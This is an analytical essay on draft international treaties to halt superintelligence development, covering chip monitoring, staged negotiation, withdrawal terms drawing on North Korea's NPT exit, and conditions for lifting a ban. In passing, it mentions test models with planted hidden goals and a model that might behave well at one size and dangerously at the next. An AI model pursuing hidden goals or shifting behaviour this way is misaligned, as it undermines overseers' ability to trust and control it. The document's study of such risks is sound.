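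States that sign a treaty can set up a preparatory commission to get its institutions ready, as the signatories of the Chemical Weapons Convention did in 1993. Their commission spent four years writing procedures and training inspectors, and inspections began within a few months of the convention taking effect in April 1997.

The test ban's commission has been preparing for the treaty to take effect since November 1996. At the end of 2025 it had 325 staff, a budget of $139 million and 293 certified monitoring stations out of a planned 321. Its network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that President Trump has accused Russia and China of secret tests, which both deny. But the commission can't send inspectors to suspected test sites until the treaty takes effect, so it can't check the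 accusation on the ground. The commission is also short of money. It had collected about 84% of the year's dues by the end of 2025, down from about 95% a year earlier.

A commission for AI could do less from outside a country. Shock waves from a nuclear explosion cross borders, so a station in one country can detect a test in another, but a training run gives outsiders few signs of what the chips are doing. The commission would therefore depend on voluntary cooperation. It could count new chips at factories in Taiwan if the authorities there agreed, try out monitoring devices in data centres whose operators were willing, and train inspectors. The devices need years of development, so this work would be worth funding even if nobody knew when the treaty would start.

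The commission could not hold back AI in the meantime. The main nuclear powers stopped testing in the 1990s, after they had already tested their weapons many times. AI companies would have no similar reason to stop training larger models.

### From a joint declaration to a full halt

Scher and colleagues describe six stages, the first four leading up to their agreement. They call this a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation, and they don't specify what would trigger the move from one stage to the next. The last column below lists possible triggers.

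| Stage | Main steps | Who would act | Possible trigger for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First transparency | Pledge not to be first to use AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; start tracking chips | American and Chinese leaders and their agencies | Both countries can list their large clusters |
| 2. Regular disclosure | Secure channels, confidential yearly reports on important systems, advance notice of large training runs | AI and cybersecurity officials | A year of reports that match each side's intelligence |
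| 3. Negotiated limits | Negotiate the ban and test ways to monitor chips | Diplomats and technical teams, joined by other states | The tests detect a deliberately hidden run, and both countries ratify |
| 4. Full halt | Enforce the limits on training, chips and research | Executive Council and Coalition Technical Body | None, because stage 5 can start at once |
| 5. Solving the problems | Research how to control superintelligence and limit its social harms | The Council and national institutions | The conditions for lifting the ban are met |
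| 6. Superintelligence | Build it using the solutions found | Not specified | None |

The channel for reporting AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 would fit into the second stage. A good precedent for the third stage is the 1974 treaty that limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The two countries argued for years about how to measure each other's explosions. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

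Scher and colleagues also list steps that governments could take today, most of them for the United States:

- Federal agencies could form a group to develop chips that report their location.
- A government team could assess American and foreign models, with AI companies briefing officials privately on their newest systems.
- Researchers could test how much satellite images and public records reveal about data centres.
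- The United States and China could set up hotlines and agree on standards for releasing models that might help someone make biological weapons.

An American government opposed to any treaty might still want the first two, to catch chip smugglers and keep up with the technology. The list also recommends keeping advanced chipmaking in a small group of countries, which would leave inspectors fewer factories to watch. But if the group excludes China, China has more reason to build its own supply chain, which inspectors would then have to monitor too.

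### Whether to start small

The two MIRI drafts differ on whether to start small. Scher and colleagues favour proceeding in stages because neither government is ready for a halt, and because arms control has usually developed this way. MIRI adds that political will can appear suddenly, for example after a near miss. Governments that had already counted their chips and tested their monitoring could then act much faster.

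The notes to the September draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advise against smaller steps. They call the situation "already clearly out-of-hand" and say it is unlikely to become much clearer before it is too late. Scher and colleagues themselves acknowledge that waiting has risks. Chips would spread, and governments might build secret data centres, which probably don't exist on a large scale yet. Somebody might also train a model too dangerous to run without controls on its use.

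The limits would also become much less effective. If the first three stages took three years and the computation needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, a run at the Strict Threshold would then match one that takes 2.7×10^25 FLOP today. If it fell tenfold a year, the run would match one that takes 10^27 FLOP today, twice the size of Grok 4's run. Negotiators would then have to set much lower limits, which would affect many more people.

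This is a strong argument against beginning with declarations but a weaker one against beginning with chips. Recording every new chip would make a later ban easier to check, because inspectors would have fewer unrecorded chips to find, whereas a pledge about cyberattacks would not help with this. The two governments could also agree early that nobody would exceed the largest training run so far. This limit would take away nothing either country already has, and the second stage's advance notices would help them check compliance.

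Governments could also agree in advance on an event that would start the full halt, so they would not have to find the political will during a crisis. One candidate is AI doing most of the research at a leading company. But AI already speeds up research at Anthropic so much that governments might find they had agreed to an almost immediate halt.

### Rewriting the treaty

Raising or lowering a training limit is a technical change under both drafts, but changing the treaty's purpose or voting rules takes an amendment. Any single party can block an amendment under the September draft, whereas the November draft lets the United States and China amend the treaty by themselves and limits the other parties to making recommendations.

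The September rule would probably prevent amendments, as happened with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which its members have never amended. The November rule is worse for smaller states than it first appears, because a party that left over an amendment would have to give up its large chip clusters under the withdrawal article. Brazil, for instance, might have to choose between taking on duties it had never accepted and losing its data centres. An amendment that adds duties should also need the support of most other parties.

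Both drafts provide for a review conference every three years. Miotti's draft has one every year, which suits the technology better. Scher and colleagues accept that three years may be too long.

### Leaving, and what North Korea did

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave if extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The member must give three months' notice to the other members and the Security Council, and explain its reasons. The notice period is meant to give the Council time to respond.

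North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985 and gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, after the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected nuclear waste sites. It suspended the notice that June, one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. The Security Council did nothing, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal*. Three months later, China and Russia blocked even a statement by the Council, the Acronym Institute reported. The treaty's members never formally decided whether North Korea had left, though NTI, an American nuclear-risk organisation, gives 10 April 2003 as the generally accepted date.

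North Korea did not test a bomb until October 2006, so the Security Council had more than three years to act before the test. A government that left an AI treaty with its chips intact could start a banned training run the day its membership ended.

Both MIRI drafts copy the "supreme interests" wording but make leaving much harder. A government must give 12 months' notice. During that time it must cooperate with inspectors and either hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, other states may still take Protective Actions against it. Scher and colleagues found no earlier treaty with such strict conditions.

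The conditions remove one attraction of leaving the AI treaty, because a country that left would lose the hardware that made leaving worthwhile. By contrast, the European Society of International Law's *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* notes that withdrawal would put Iran in the same legal position as Israel, India and Pakistan, whose nuclear programmes other states can't challenge under that treaty.

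But the conditions depend on a departing government's cooperation, and few governments would surrender their data centres because of a treaty they were abandoning. In the November draft, the Executive Council must approve whoever takes the chips, so if the United States were leaving, it could veto where its own chips went. The draft also doesn't explain how the Council would work with only China left on it.

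Scher and colleagues suggest stronger barriers, which they left out of the text. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Important data centres could be in third countries, whose governments could seize them. The chip approvals seem the best of these options, because the chips would stop working without anyone attacking or seizing them. But the approvals would have to be frequent, and a government might fear that its rivals would use them as leverage in an unrelated dispute.

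The treaty should include a sentence specifying that suspending a withdrawal notice cancels it. Otherwise, a country could suspend its notice after 364 days and later count those days towards its withdrawal, as North Korea did with all but one of its required days.

### When the ban could end

The agreement has no expiry date, so the ban would continue until governments lifted it. Scher and colleagues think that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They suggest four conditions for lifting the ban but don't settle the details. Two concern alignment, which means making an AI pursue the goals people intend.

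| Condition | Possible evidence | Who could judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems | They repeatedly find hidden goals that other scientists have planted in test models | Independent scientists |
| Experts agree that the methods would work on a superintelligence | Published estimates of the remaining risk | The same scientists, after outside review |
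| Strong controls prevent misuse and theft | Hired attackers fail to steal a model | The treaty body's inspectors |
| A globally monitored project is ready to proceed cautiously | Agreed rules, sites and staff | Governments |

The evidence and judges in the table are suggestions, since the draft names nobody to certify the conditions. World leaders might add other conditions, such as having a plan to deal with mass unemployment or to prevent a few people from gaining too much power.

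The second condition is the hardest to test, because the ban would prevent anyone from building the system that the methods are meant to control. Scientists would have to reason from weaker models, and a method that works on those could fail on a much more capable system. The November draft allows larger training runs for safety evaluations, which would let scientists test the methods on more capable models but also bring them closer to building the system the ban is meant to prevent.

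Miotti's draft says its international agency may lift the cap if it has "compelling evidence" that it can build superintelligence safely. But the same agency would do the research, so it would be judging its own work. In the November draft, the United States and China would in practice make the decision. The September draft is inconsistent, because removing the ban would require every party's consent, but a majority of the Executive Council could raise the training limit so far that the ban had little effect.

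Requiring two decisions would be safer. First, a scientific panel would have to certify that the two conditions on alignment had been met, and inspectors would have to certify the controls on misuse. Governments would then decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

The treaty should also specify whether governments must lift the ban once the conditions are met or may choose to keep it. The International Whaling Commission left this unclear in 1982, when it voted to suspend commercial whaling and promised to reconsider by 1990, after an assessment of whale stocks. Its scientists later worked out a method for setting safe catches, which the commission accepted in 1994. But lifting the ban needed three-quarters of the votes, and many members had come to oppose whaling altogether. Japan left in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. For superintelligence, it is safer to let governments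 keep the ban, though a government that had met every condition would resent this.

#### A panel that cannot agree

On a panel of 30 scientists, 24 might put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and the other six at 30%. A simple vote would pass by four to one. But the average estimate would be 6.8%, or 6% even if the 24 saw no risk. Neither average is far below the 10% that Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable.

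The average is a crude guide because the six could be wrong or could be the only ones to have noticed a flaw. The panel should publish each member's estimate and reasons, then look for an experiment for which the two groups predict different results. The ban would stay in place during the experiment. This caution makes sense because governments can lift a ban later but can't undo a superintelligence.

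A few members could still block the project forever, and governments that wanted a permanent ban would try to appoint members who would do so. The treaty could require a blocking minority of at least a fifth of the panel, and make those who block the project explain every two years what evidence would change their minds. It should also bar anyone who would profit from the decision from serving on the panel. Finding enough independent experts might be difficult after a long ban on much of their field.

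#### A government that says it is ready

An American president might announce in 2035 that American scientists had solved alignment, and ask China to help lift the ban. Under the November draft, China could refuse. It might do so even if the claim was true, because the United States would probably build a superintelligence first. The United States, in turn, would be tempted to make the claim before it was sure.

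Outsiders could not judge the claim without seeing the work. But if the United States published everything, it might reveal how to build more powerful models. The panel could examine the work in a sealed facility and test it on models that the American team had never seen. If the work passed, the United States should publish the safety methods and keep the rest secret.

China's objection would be weaker if a joint project built the first superintelligence. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from the research organisation Forethought, includes a plain-English draft treaty for a joint project. Such a project could raise its training limit tenfold at a time, from 10^24 FLOP to 10^25 and then 10^26, with a review after each step. Small steps would give the scientists more chances to notice a problem, but a model might behave well at one size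 and dangerously at the next.

If China still refused, the United States could give 12 months' notice and surrender its chips, but it would then be unable to use its own discovery. A president who was certain of the science would be more likely to keep the chips and break the treaty. Even without a scientific breakthrough, leaders who suspected a rival's secret project might abandon the agreement and try to build a superintelligence first, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.
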